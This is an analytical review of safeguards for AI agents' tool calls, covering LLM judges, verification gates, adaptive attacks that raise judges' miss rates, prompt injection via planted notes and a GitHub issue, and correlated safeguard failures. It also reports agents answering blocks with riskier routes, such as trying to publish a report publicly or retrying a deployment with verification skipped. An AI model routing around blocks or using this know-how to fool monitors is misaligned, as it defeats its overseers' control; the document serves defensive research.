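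The 9.1% recovery rate counts only denied actions that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement, for example by getting the customer's confirmation. The rate is less bad than it looks, because many denied actions should never run. The largest model went from 3 recoveries to 10 when it was given reasons for the denials, while the smallest stayed at 5.

Software can sometimes correct a denied call without the model. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a denied call permissible, such as refunding to the original payment method. They found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. They ran the search on recorded denials, so it is unknown whether agents would complete more tasks with it.

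Retrying a call whose outcome is unclear can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If the refund service times out, it may already have sent the money. The guard therefore records each approved call before the tool runs, and counts a one-time operation as used if its outcome is unknown.

Explaining a block does not help if nobody can grant the missing permission. In a separate test of prompt injection, Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

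*RAIL Guard* (2026) found no measurable loss in task completion, which stayed between 34% and 38% across 1,600 runs per condition with four models. Its guardrails raised the share of safe runs from 89.4% to 92.9%. In the 31 cases where an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, it never switched to another unsafe call, but with so few cases the true rate of such switches could be as high as 9%.

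### A strict gate and a lighter one

Ray measured how blocking affects attacks and ordinary work. An agent based on Qwen2.5 7B worked on AgentDojo tasks while exposed to injected text meant to redirect it. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and the software dropped any call whose score reached a threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
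| Judge and threshold | – | Qwen2.5 3B, 0.5 | Qwen2.5 7B, 0.7 |
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, mainly because it blocked most calls. If a gate blocked 78% of calls at random and the agent never retried, about 10 of the 45 attacks would still succeed, assuming each needed only one call. The judge's choice of which calls to block may therefore have stopped fairly few additional attacks. The lighter gate's overall effect could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

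On the office tasks, none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. A team whose agent already resists nearly all attacks could see a similar drop in task completion with almost no gain in security.

A judge that scored well on a fixed test wasn't necessarily useful as a gate. Gemma 2 9B was among the better judges in Ray's tests on single instructions, but as a gate it didn't significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. Task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

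### How a block can lead to a new violation

An agent that can't do what it planned may try something worse. This happened in two incidents at Anthropic, though both began with an ordinary failure rather than a verifier's block. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked this attempt. In the other, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification.

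Ray looked for this effect by comparing 389 pairs of episodes with the same task and attack. In 34 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the strict gate, and in 5 pairs only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking redirected the agent into attacks that would not otherwise have succeeded. Some of these cases may be random variation, since the counts also changed between runs on the same tasks. In the main experiment, 45 attacks succeeded without a gate and 4 with the strict one, compared with 38 and 9 in the paired rerun.

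Regardless of those counts, logs from unguarded runs can't show what an agent would do after a block, because they contain no blocks. For example, two shop assistants might both send a fraudulent refund when a planted note tells them to, and then finish, leaving identical logs. If a check blocks the refund, one apologises and stops, while the other emails the attacker a gift voucher. Collecting more logs of the same kind wouldn't help the shop tell which assistant it has. Ray proves this for two simple systems with the same logs and the same judge accuracy but different costs of preventing every violation.

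Ray also works through a small model of retries in which a check should remember its own blocks. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of high-scoring proposals are violations, compared with 20% of low-scoring ones. The episode ends if the check allows the proposal, but if the check blocks it, the agent makes a second one, which always scores 0.2. But this second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high score and 2% after a blocked low score.

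If at most 5% of episodes may contain a violation, the best rule that takes the first score into account blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a rule that uses only the current score and step, and 1.14 for a single fixed threshold. The probabilities are invented, but the shop should still check a call more strictly if it comes straight after a suspicious one.

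### Delay and the order of checks

Rajagopalan and Rao report that coded checks, such as validating a file path or detecting personal data, take 30 to 400 microseconds, while language-model checks take 150 to 500 milliseconds. For a task with 20 calls, one coded check per call adds at most 8 milliseconds, and one language-model check per call adds 3 to 10 seconds. Signature and policy checks add little time, since the whole enforcement point takes less than a millisecond without a language model. The personal-data figure probably refers to pattern matching, because a trained model that recognises names would normally take longer.

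In a pipeline where any check can block a call, running the fastest checks first saves time only on calls that an early check blocks. Most calls are harmless and have to pass every check whatever the order, so the saving is smaller than one might expect.

Pipelines save more when a simple check can approve a call, so that the more compute-intensive one never runs. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search, and file edits inside the user's project, without consulting the classifier. All other actions go to the two-stage classifier described earlier. If its fast stage took 150 milliseconds and its slow stage 500, the average delay for a harmless action would be about 190 milliseconds, because only 8.5% of harmless actions reach the slow stage. The slow stage also reuses nearly all of the text the model has already processed, which lowers its token cost.

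The drawback is that no later check examines what the fast check wrongly clears, which is why the fast stage is biased towards blocking. A shop could let an exact rule clear read-only queries for the customer's own order, but shouldn't let a pattern match clear outgoing emails.

### What approvals cost people

Human review is the slowest check and, on the available evidence, an unreliable one. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. The study with planted commands gives better evidence, because testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%.

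People also switch off checks that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that script to run. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its automatic code reviewer to reduce false alarms, reasoning that users bypass noisy tools.

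*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that each request uses up. In Turan's model, sending more calls to a person improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse. This is a modelling result, not a study of real reviewers, but it fits the decline Anthropic measured over long sessions.

Improving the prompts may help as much as showing fewer of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. The shop's employee would then see "Pay 40 dollars to customer 812 for order 5127, no return recorded, cannot be reversed" instead of `refund(5127, 40)`.

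## How much detection remains when an attacker adapts to the check?

A check often catches far fewer attacks when the attacker adapts to it than it does in tests on fixed attacks, and nobody can predict how many fewer. In one experiment, a single fixed change to the text that LLM judges read raised the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Adding more checks recovers only part of the loss. Detectors can still stop many attacks, but a miss rate calibrated on ordinary attacks doesn't hold against someone who can adjust the text.

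### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of the detection rates given so far come from static evaluations. In Shire and Kim's tests, the attacker draws texts from a fixed distribution, gets no feedback from the detector and doesn't adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, points out that a real attacker can revise an injection until it works. Adapting can only help this attacker, who can always fall back on the original text. Liu therefore calls the small classifiers' detection rates upper bounds. The classifiers' false-positive rates on harmless outputs don't depend on the attacker, so a company can measure the burden of false alarms even though static tests give only an upper limit on a detector's benefit.

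*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that adaptive attacks defeat many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filter models.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard and two other defences let few fixed attacks succeed, but up to 50% of adaptive ones. The difference between these rates overstates the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

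Fixed attacks can have a low success rate even without a defence. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect. Adaptive attacks succeeded at a significant rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack. They succeeded less often than the fixed attack against some weak defences, because the benchmark requires every new injection to differ from the original ones.

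*RAISED* describes an attempt to optimise attacks against its own defence. The attempt made no progress in most configurations, but the paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, because a better search might still succeed.

### The robustness margin

Ray formally models an attacker who can change what the judge reads but not what the action does. In the shop, the judge of `refund(5127, 40)` might also read the delivery note. Whoever wrote the note can then influence the judge's score, but the refund still pays out 40 dollars. The attacker may know the judge and its threshold, and can choose new text at every step, but can change only a limited amount of the text.

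The robustness margin, η, is the most that any such change can raise the miss rate, whatever the threshold. As explained earlier, calibrating each call to an average miss rate of at most δ/H limits the risk for a task of H calls to δ. The attacker can raise each call's miss rate to at most δ/H + η. Adding this up over H calls gives Ray's Theorem 5:

risk per task ≤ min(1, δ + Hη).

With a 5% target, 10 calls and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is 5% + 10 × 2% = 25%. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the bound is 205%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

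| Margin | Ray's bound | Risk if all 10 calls are violations | Risk if only one call is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 2 points | 25% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 20 points | 100% | 90% | 20.5% |

The last two columns assume that the judge misses as many violations as the calibration and margin permit, and the third also assumes that its misses are independent. The bound is therefore close to the real risk when an attacker can make the agent attempt a violation at every step, but far too high when a task contains only one attempt.

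Exact checks that don't read the attacker's text, such as the shop's cap on refunds, have a margin of zero.

### One change, eleven judges

Ray measured the miss rates of 11 judges on AgentDojo's 35 attack goals, first in their original wording and then with the same change, chosen in advance, applied to every goal. Each judge blocked at a score of 0.5 or more. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges. Amazon's Nova Pro had the largest increase, from 11% to 71%, and Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges in Ray's other tests, went from 23% to 80%.

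Results for the other three models are inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer goals after the change, but with only 35 goals this could be chance. Llama 3.1 8B looks fairly robust, with its miss rate rising from 11% to 20%, but its AUC on this benchmark is only 0.66, so it can reach such a low miss rate only by flagging at least a quarter of the harmless user tasks.

These increases show only that the margin is at least a certain size, because the margin depends on the most damaging change at the worst threshold. A judge that resisted this change might fail on another. But for a task with 10 calls and a 5% target, a margin of 9.5 points or more already makes the bound useless.

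The experiment also used a fixed threshold instead of a calibrated one. In a smaller test on hand-picked tool calls, Ray calibrated Qwen2.5 3B to miss at most 10% of violations. It missed 3.7% of the original violations, but 88.9% after the most effective change Ray tried.

### Calibrating to a stricter target

If the shop knows the margin η, it can restore the original limit by calibrating each call to δ/H − η instead of δ/H. For a 5% limit over 10 calls, δ/H is 0.5%, so this works only if the margin is below 0.5 percentage points. With a margin of 0.3 points, the shop must calibrate each call to 0.2%, which requires at least 499 example violations instead of 199.

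A stricter target also blocks more harmless calls. If the shop accepts a 25% miss rate on a single call, the judge with three possible scores from the section on false alarms has to block 5.5% of harmless calls when there is no attacker. With a margin of 15 points for an attacker, the shop has to calibrate the judge to a 10% miss rate, which blocks 10% of harmless calls. If the attacker can give violations any score that harmless calls receive, the shop can guarantee that it catches every violation only by blocking all calls.

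The main difficulty is that the shop needs a proven upper limit on the margin, but testing can only provide a lower limit. Ray's alternatives are a stronger judge or a design that gives attackers less influence over what the judge reads. For example, the shop could withhold the delivery note from the judge, but the judge would then lose the evidence that an instruction came from the note rather than the customer.

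### Do similar checks fail together?

Engineers knew long before language models that separately built components can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* measured this for checks on agents' actions, using 560 actions that a check should block and no adaptive attacker. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.1%, but in fact both missed 5.2%. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent layers:

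log(joint miss rate) / log(average miss rate) = log 0.052 / log 0.105 ≈ 1.3,

where the average is the geometric mean. Pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and using different vendors added little. A set of 174 text patterns combined with one judge was worth 1.8 to 2.1.

That advantage may disappear if an attacker knows the patterns and can avoid them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 53% of the actions in a collection about cloud systems, which they weren't written for, compared with about 6% in the other two collections.

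In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested safeguards against attackers who knew about them. They protected Vicuna 7B, a small chat model from 2023, with a safety model that classifies prompts and replies, and with six lighter safeguards, including text filters and classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activations. The attacks were jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests.

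| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – |
| Best of the six lighter ones | 65% | – |
| All six lighter ones | 57% | 47% |
| Safety model alone | 3% | – |
| All seven | 2% | 2% |

The six lighter safeguards together stopped fewer attacks than their separate results predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone. Nearly all the protection came from the safety model, but its strength also depended on the attacker. It let through 19% of a second kind of attack, which had one thirtieth of the search budget, compared with 3% of the first.

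The full stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, while Vicuna alone refused 8%. The predicted rate for the stack was 60%. A team that adds up the false alarms of its separate checks could therefore underestimate the total if some checks change the text that other checks receive.

The safeguards clearly didn't fail independently, but this may not be because they are similar. The highest correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.646, hardly more than the 0.620 between two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The percentages probably don't carry over to current models or to prompt injection.

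### Limits on attempts and short refusals

Limiting the number of attempts lowers an attacker's chance of getting a violation past the check. Suppose that each attempted violation has a 20.5% chance of passing, as in the example with a margin of 20 points, and that attempts are independent. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 90%. That chance falls to 50% if the software ends the task after the third block, and to 20.5% if it does so after the first.

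Repeated attempts at an attack are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, in which an attack on the model operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success within 200 would be practically certain, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

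A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that a system is safe either. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a test in which 6,000 attempts failed. Statistically, this puts the success rate of similar independent attempts below about 0.05%, but it doesn't guarantee safety against a more skilled attacker. Willison thinks newer models are much harder to attack, but still advises against using them where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reports that none of the 13 models in a competition with 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks was immune.

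Limits on attempts also work only if the software can tell which attempts come from the same attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studied attackers whose accounts the service couldn't connect. Two defences let through 8.75% and 0% of attacks on the first attempt, but about 99% after one retry.

Short refusal messages hide why a request was blocked, but attackers can still see that it was. In the same study, attackers who learned only whether each request had passed reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 99.8% for attackers who knew the true pass rates. Withholding the reason also leads agents to waste more calls on repeated attempts, as Sankar and colleagues found.

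### The case for keeping detectors

Liu recommends using a detector as a filter in addition to defences built into the system. A filter that an expert can eventually get past may still stop less determined attackers and make others work harder.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that detectors such as Prompt Guard caught roughly 70% to 100% of prompts from published jailbreak attacks. Some of these attacks had succeeded more than 90% of the time against models without a filter. Few of the published attacks were designed to get past a filter, so the result mostly measures detection of attacks that don't adapt to the check.

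Anthropic provides better evidence from tests with an adaptive attacker, which had 100 attempts in each browser environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate fell from 8.0% to 7.6% with the previous safeguards and to 1.4% with the improved ones. These rates are shares of individual attempts, so the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is higher. Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards, and other attackers might do better.

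Whether a weakened detector is still worth running depends on what it protects. In the earlier cost example, the shop's judge blocked only high scores and missed 4 of 10 attacks in 10,000 calls. If attackers adapted and raised the miss rate by 40 percentage points, the judge would miss 8. For emails, the total cost would rise from 4,200 to 8,200 dollars, still less than the 10,000 dollars it would be without a check. For refunds, it would rise from 400 to 600 dollars, and the shop would do better to switch the judge off and rely on its exact cap.

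Detectors also leave a record. Even if each adapted attempt has an 80% chance of passing, an attacker who makes 10 independent attempts has an 89% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The alarm may come too late to prevent the damage, but the shop can use it to find the other attempts. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples, then reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. A review like this can miss attacks that neither the detector nor the reviewers recognise.

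## How can error-prone checks be added without weakening a deterministic guarantee?

An error-prone check cannot weaken a deterministic guarantee if it can only block calls that the core policy already allows. Every call that runs then satisfies the policy, however often the check is wrong. The guarantee no longer holds if a call changes after approval, or if passing the check allows something that the policy would otherwise forbid. Even when the guarantee holds, the check can still block harmless calls, and harm that the policy permits can still occur.

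### Why a veto cannot widen a policy

Rajagopalan and Rao state that custom verifiers "can only add restrictions, never remove them". The simple form of this claim has a short proof. Let A be the set of calls that the core policy allows, and let V₁, …, Vₖ be the sets of calls that each of k verifiers passes. If a call runs only when the policy allows it and every verifier passes it, the set of calls that run is

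R = A ∩ V₁ ∩ … ∩ Vₖ.

Any call in R is in all of these sets, so it is in A. This holds however inaccurate the verifiers are. Suppose the shop's assistant requests 1,000 refunds, 970 of them within the limit of 100, and a useless verifier passes or blocks each one with equal probability. About 485 refunds will run, all within the limit. The checks can run in any order, as long as the policy engine and the verifiers examine the same call.

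The paper's Theorem 1, called monotonic restriction, says something similar about policies. If π(P) is the set of operations that a policy P permits, then for i < j

π(P₀ ∩ … ∩ Pⱼ) ⊆ π(P₀ ∩ … ∩ Pᵢ).

Adding a policy never expands permissions. The theorem covers only declarative policies, not verifiers, which can be any code. For verifiers, the guarantee assumes that every stage must approve a call and that a verifier does nothing except return a verdict.

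The second assumption is that the verifier runs separately, without access to keys, policies or tools. Rajagopalan and Rao write that the first three stages still hold if a verifier is compromised, but that is safe to rely on only if this assumption is met. By default, the enforcement points in this design run inside the application's own process, and a compromised verifier in the same process could conceivably call the refund tool itself or change the stored limit.

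The subset argument also doesn't cover how the verifier changes the agent's behavior. It shows only that the policy allows every call that runs. As Ray's reruns suggest, an agent may respond to a block with a harmful call that it would not otherwise have made. In the shop, that call would still have to satisfy the core policy.

### What a blocking check can enforce

In 2000, Schneider analysed execution monitors, which watch a running program and stop it before a forbidden step. According to Ray, these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule, such as "no refund above 100", whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps.

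Ray's Theorem 1 extends this to a gate that allows or blocks each of an agent's calls. To enforce a rule, the gate must be sound, meaning that the calls that run never break the rule, and transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if all the agent's proposed calls comply. By the theorem, a deterministic gate can be both exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine from the calls so far whether the next one would break it.

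One half of the proof constructs a gate that records the calls that have run and blocks any call that would break the rule. The other half shows that a transparent gate can't enforce a rule that isn't a safety property, such as "a confirmation email eventually follows every refund". An assistant that never sends the email breaks this rule, but at every moment it could still comply. The gate therefore has to allow each step, and so it allows the violation.

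Adding a heuristic verifier leaves the gate sound for the core policy, but the first false alarm makes the gate no longer transparent. For the verifier's own rule, such as "no other customer's data in an email", the gate is neither sound nor transparent, because the verifier misses violations as well as raising false alarms. Ray's theorem would cover that rule only if a check could determine without error whether a text contains personal data.

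The subset argument also applies only to prohibitions. If the shop must confirm every refund by email, a scanner that wrongly blocks a confirmation makes the shop breach that duty. A core policy made up only of permissions and limits would not detect the breach.

### Calls that change after approval

The proof assumes that the policy engine approved the exact call that runs. A verifier that rewrites arguments can break this assumption. For example, a verifier that tidies number formats could turn a refund of "40,00" into 4000 after the engine has approved it as 40. Masking an email address and restoring it just before `send_email` runs has the same weakness, because the engine checked only the placeholder.

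Rewriting a call is safe if the policy engine evaluates the new version before it runs. Ray calls a substitution prefix-safe if the history with the new call added still complies with the rule. Such substitutions can save some useful calls that a gate would otherwise have to block, but they don't let it enforce any additional rules. The shop can restore addresses, convert currencies and look up account numbers before checking the finished call.

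*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a case where signatures don't help. A policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9", and a later component, the adapter, translates that name into a bank account. An attacker who controls the adapter can substitute their own account and sign the result. The signature is valid because it shows only which component produced the payment. The tool is still an approved one, and a permit issued after the translation would match the attacker's payment.

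The content can also change while the arguments stay the same. Suppose `send_email` takes the name of a template, and the verifier reads and approves that template. If a colleague edits it before the email is sent, the customer receives unchecked text. To prevent this, the shop can pass the checked text itself to the tool, or record a digest of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and reject the call if the digest no longer matches.

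### Verdicts that become permissions

A policy can require an attestation. In Rajagopalan and Rao's example, it allows a data export only after an "anonymization-completed" record exists. The record proves that the anonymization step ran, but the data may still contain personal information.

Suppose the shop wants to export 1,000 delivery notes, 50 of which contain personal data, and its anonymiser finds 80% of those 50. The export will have a valid attestation but still contain 10 notes with personal data. The policy engine will have worked correctly, since it guarantees only that no export happens before the anonymiser has run.

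Requiring the attestation weakens the guarantee only if it replaces a stricter rule. If the shop used to allow exports freely, the attestation is an extra restriction. But if the shop used to ban exports and lifted the ban because an anonymiser became available, any personal data the anonymiser misses can now be disclosed, which was impossible before. Because passing the check now permits an export, the core policy depends on the check's miss rate.

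Attestations also need to identify what they cover. The paper's sample policies refer to them by name, such as `analysis_done`. A name alone would not stop the shop from anonymising one file and exporting another in the same session. To prevent that, the signed record would also need to contain a digest of the anonymised file, and the engine would need to compare it with the file being exported.

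Text can also turn into a permission when an agent simply copies it into a tool call. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, considers an agent that reads the word "approved" in a log or an issue report and copies it into a field that records approval. The call passes a check of names and types because its format is correct. In the shop, if the refund tool accepted an `approved` argument written by the model, the model could fill it in from a delivery note saying that the manager has approved a refund. The tool should look up the approval in the shop's own records instead.

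### Overrides and looser limits

An override that skips only the verifiers doesn't affect the core guarantee, but one that skips the policy engine removes it. For example, an employee might release an email that the scanner has flagged, or the software might accept a call after three rejections, as in one of the experiments described earlier. In both cases the shop loses the verifier's protection, but every call that runs is still one that the policy allows.

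Rajagopalan and Rao's policy language follows monotonic restriction, which means that adding a policy to a combination never grants more access. The language therefore has no overrides. For emergencies, administrators create a temporary group whose access expires. In the paper's example, the group requires the security chief's approval and lasts two hours. This is easier to audit than an exception, but it can still widen what someone may do, because moving a person to a different group replaces their combination of policies instead of adding to it.

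The guarantee can also weaken without any change to the software. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from 100 to 500 because a fraud judge now examines every refund. If fraudsters always ask for the maximum, each attempt cost the shop 100 before the change. If the judge misses 30% of attempts, each now costs 150 on average, and each successful one costs 500. The change reduces losses only if the miss rate is below 20% and stays there after attackers adapt. The subset argument still holds, but for a policy that now permits larger frauds.

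### When a check crashes or times out

A verifier that fails open doesn't break the core guarantee either, because any call it lets through has already satisfied the policy. But the shop loses whatever the verifier itself ensured, which can also be a deterministic guarantee. For example, a verifier enforces the shop's exact cap of 2,000 dollars a day on refunds. If the data store that holds the count becomes unreachable and the verifier fails open, the daily cap disappears, although each refund is still limited to 100 dollars. Exact checks like this should therefore fail closed.

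For a heuristic check, the choice depends on how much harm each type of error does and on who can cause the failure. Suppose a judge misses 20% of attacks and times out at random on 1% of calls.

| Setting | Effect on harmless calls | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | None | The miss rate rises from 20% to 20.8% |
| Fail closed | The timeouts alone block at least one call in 18% of 20-call tasks | The miss rate falls to 19.8% |

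Failing open seems better for low-value actions if the judge's failures are random, but an attacker who can make the judge time out would raise the miss rate to 100%. A shop that fails open should at least set off an alarm when timeouts become more frequent, and use exact limits to restrict what can happen in the meantime.

A third option is to refer calls with missing evidence to a person or another validator. Zheng and Yang's system does this when, for example, nobody has validated an invoice amount, but it refuses calls with false evidence, such as a forged signature or an expired policy. This avoids rejecting legitimate work just because a record is incomplete, though it takes up reviewers' attention.

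### Checks that disclose what they inspect

A verifier can cause harm before it returns a verdict. If the shop sends every outgoing email to an outside language model to check for personal data, the model's provider receives all 1,000 emails, including the 50 with another customer's data, even if the shop then blocks those 50.

This breaks the assumption that a verifier only returns a verdict. The call to the judge is also an invocation, so the shop's policy should apply to it. A pattern or a small model that runs on the shop's own machines avoids the problem. Masking the text first works for a judge that looks for injected instructions, but not for one that looks for personal data, since masking would remove what it has to find. Logs need the same care, because a record of each blocked email may contain the text that the check kept from leaving.

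### Blocked work and permitted harm

A verifier that blocks everything satisfies the subset argument, because the empty set is a subset of every set. An attacker who knows that the shop scans for injections could put a suspicious sentence in a delivery note to stop the assistant from processing the order. Zheng and Yang note that an attacker who controls the model can also use up computing time by repeatedly proposing calls that the system will reject. Limits for each customer contain some of this damage, but the restrict-only argument does not cover availability.

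A deterministic guarantee also does not cover harm that the policy permits. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker posts a malicious issue in a public project, and when a user's agent reads it, the agent can leak data from the user's private projects. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the demonstration used no bug in the server, because the agent worked through the user's account and so already had access to the private data. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that users could prevent the leak by carefully approving each action, but that the researchers suspect many choose "always allow".

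A policy that allows the agent to read the user's projects and write to public ones permits every step of this attack. An administrator could add a rule that a session may not write to a public project after reading a private one. That rule is exact, but somebody has to think of it first, and it would block some legitimate work.

### What 100% recall on 174 cases means

Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% recall and no false positives on 174 test cases. They count an operation as an attack if the written policy forbids it or if its signature or record is invalid. Unlike the detection rates in earlier sections, these figures mainly show that the software worked as designed in the cases tried, because an engine that applies the policy correctly blocks all such operations by definition.

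What counts as a false positive also depends on the policy. Under the paper's sample word list, blocking the harmless search for "delete my account" counts as correct. The paper reports zero false positives but doesn't give the number of harmless calls tested.

The 174 cases cover only 11 attack patterns in 18 variants, repeated across frameworks and configurations. All the frameworks use the same verification method, so many of the cases probably retest the same logic. The variants aren't a random sample of attacks. The system's developers chose them and also wrote the policies, and one developer works for the vendor. Even with a random sample, catching all 18 variants would show with 95% confidence only that recall is above about 85%. Two of the paper's eight attack categories, multi-agent attacks and policy violations, had no tests of their own.

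It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the deterministic part, because the paper doesn't give results for each stage that would show how many of the 174 cases the first three stages would have blocked alone. It lists verifiers among the defences for five of the nine OWASP risks it counts as covered, and a sixth relies on rate limits.

The paper compares its 100% with detection rates of 60% to 80% for guardrails that judge the meaning of a text, though its introduction puts their recall at "low or zero". The comparison is unequal because the guardrails have to recognise attacks that nobody has listed, while the policy engine applies an existing list. The evaluation is good evidence that the engine enforces its policies, but weak evidence about how many real attacks a company would stop by installing it.

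### Vulnerability numbers that don't match

The paper also claims complete protection against two "production CVEs" (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws). For the attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, it cites a security advisory without a CVE number. It labels the GitHub attack CVE-2025-6514.

That number belongs to a different flaw. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official entry, describes a bug in the mcp-remote package that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by sending a crafted web address. The security company JFrog registered the flaw and rated its severity 9.6 out of 10. The number was reserved on 23 June 2025, four weeks after Invariant Labs published the GitHub attack.

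Rajagopalan and Rao's tests re-enact a prompt injection, so they don't show any protection against the bug in mcp-remote. That bug appears to be triggered while the package is connecting to a server, probably before there is a tool call to check. Rajagopalan and Rao describe the GitHub attack as theft of credentials through file tools, which a ban on credential paths would stop. The original account, by Invariant Labs, instead describes leaks from private projects, and the ban would miss those if the files had ordinary names.

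A third citation is wrong. The paper lists CVE-2024-36480 as a LangChain flaw that lets attackers run code, but NVD's *CVE-2024-36480 Detail* (2024) records it as hard-coded credentials in a PC program from the printer maker Ricoh. The paper's other LangChain citation, CVE-2024-8309, does refer to LangChain. These errors don't affect the subset argument or the theorems, but they leave the claim about two production CVEs without support.

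### CONTINUITY: accounting for every change

Zheng and Yang, the founders of the security company ZAST.AI, published a remedy in September 2026 for facts that get lost or altered between one control and the next. Their system, CONTINUITY, assumes that an attacker fully controls the language model. It works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted service signs a grant that states who is asking, for which task, with which tools and within which limits.
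2. Each component that handles the request signs a receipt with digests of what it received and what it passed on. The verifier works out for itself which fields changed.
3. A changed field needs a signed statement from an independent source. For the payment to merchant 9, a trusted directory has to confirm which account belongs to that name.
4. A value from an untrusted source, such as the amount on an invoice, can fill a protected field only with a release that is bound to that exact value, field and task.
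5. The verifier issues a single-use permit for the finished action. Just before execution, the last component checks that the action still matches the permit and that the policy and the grant are still in force.

Zheng and Yang prove that every protected effect then has a complete record of authorisation if seven conditions hold. These include an authentic starting grant, a justification for every changed field, a fresh check at execution and no way to cause the effect without going through the final component. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. If the shop's assistant can also issue refunds through the payment provider's website, checks on the `refund` tool won't stop those refunds.

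The evaluation used 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variations of each, for 2,560 attacks in total.

| Controls | Attacks that caused a harmful effect |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at a gateway | 96.9% |
| Single-use permit for the final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway check and single-use permit | 65.6% |
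| CONTINUITY | 0% |

The fourth row shows the gap the system is meant to close. The gateway approves one version of the action and the permit fixes a later version, but nothing confirms that the later version follows from the earlier one. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks, each involving a legitimate change of destination, and referred all 200 ambiguous ones. The median time was 4.2 milliseconds to check a record and 7.2 milliseconds for the whole process, excluding network and model delays.

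As Zheng and Yang say themselves, the zero is a test of the software. They designed each kind of fault to break one of the obligations the system checks, so a correct implementation should catch every fault. The 20 variations of each combination share a template, so the test covers 128 distinct combinations, not 2,560 independent attacks. The weaker systems in the comparison are simplified controls that Zheng and Yang built, not commercial products. The test ran no language model, and all the effects were simulated.

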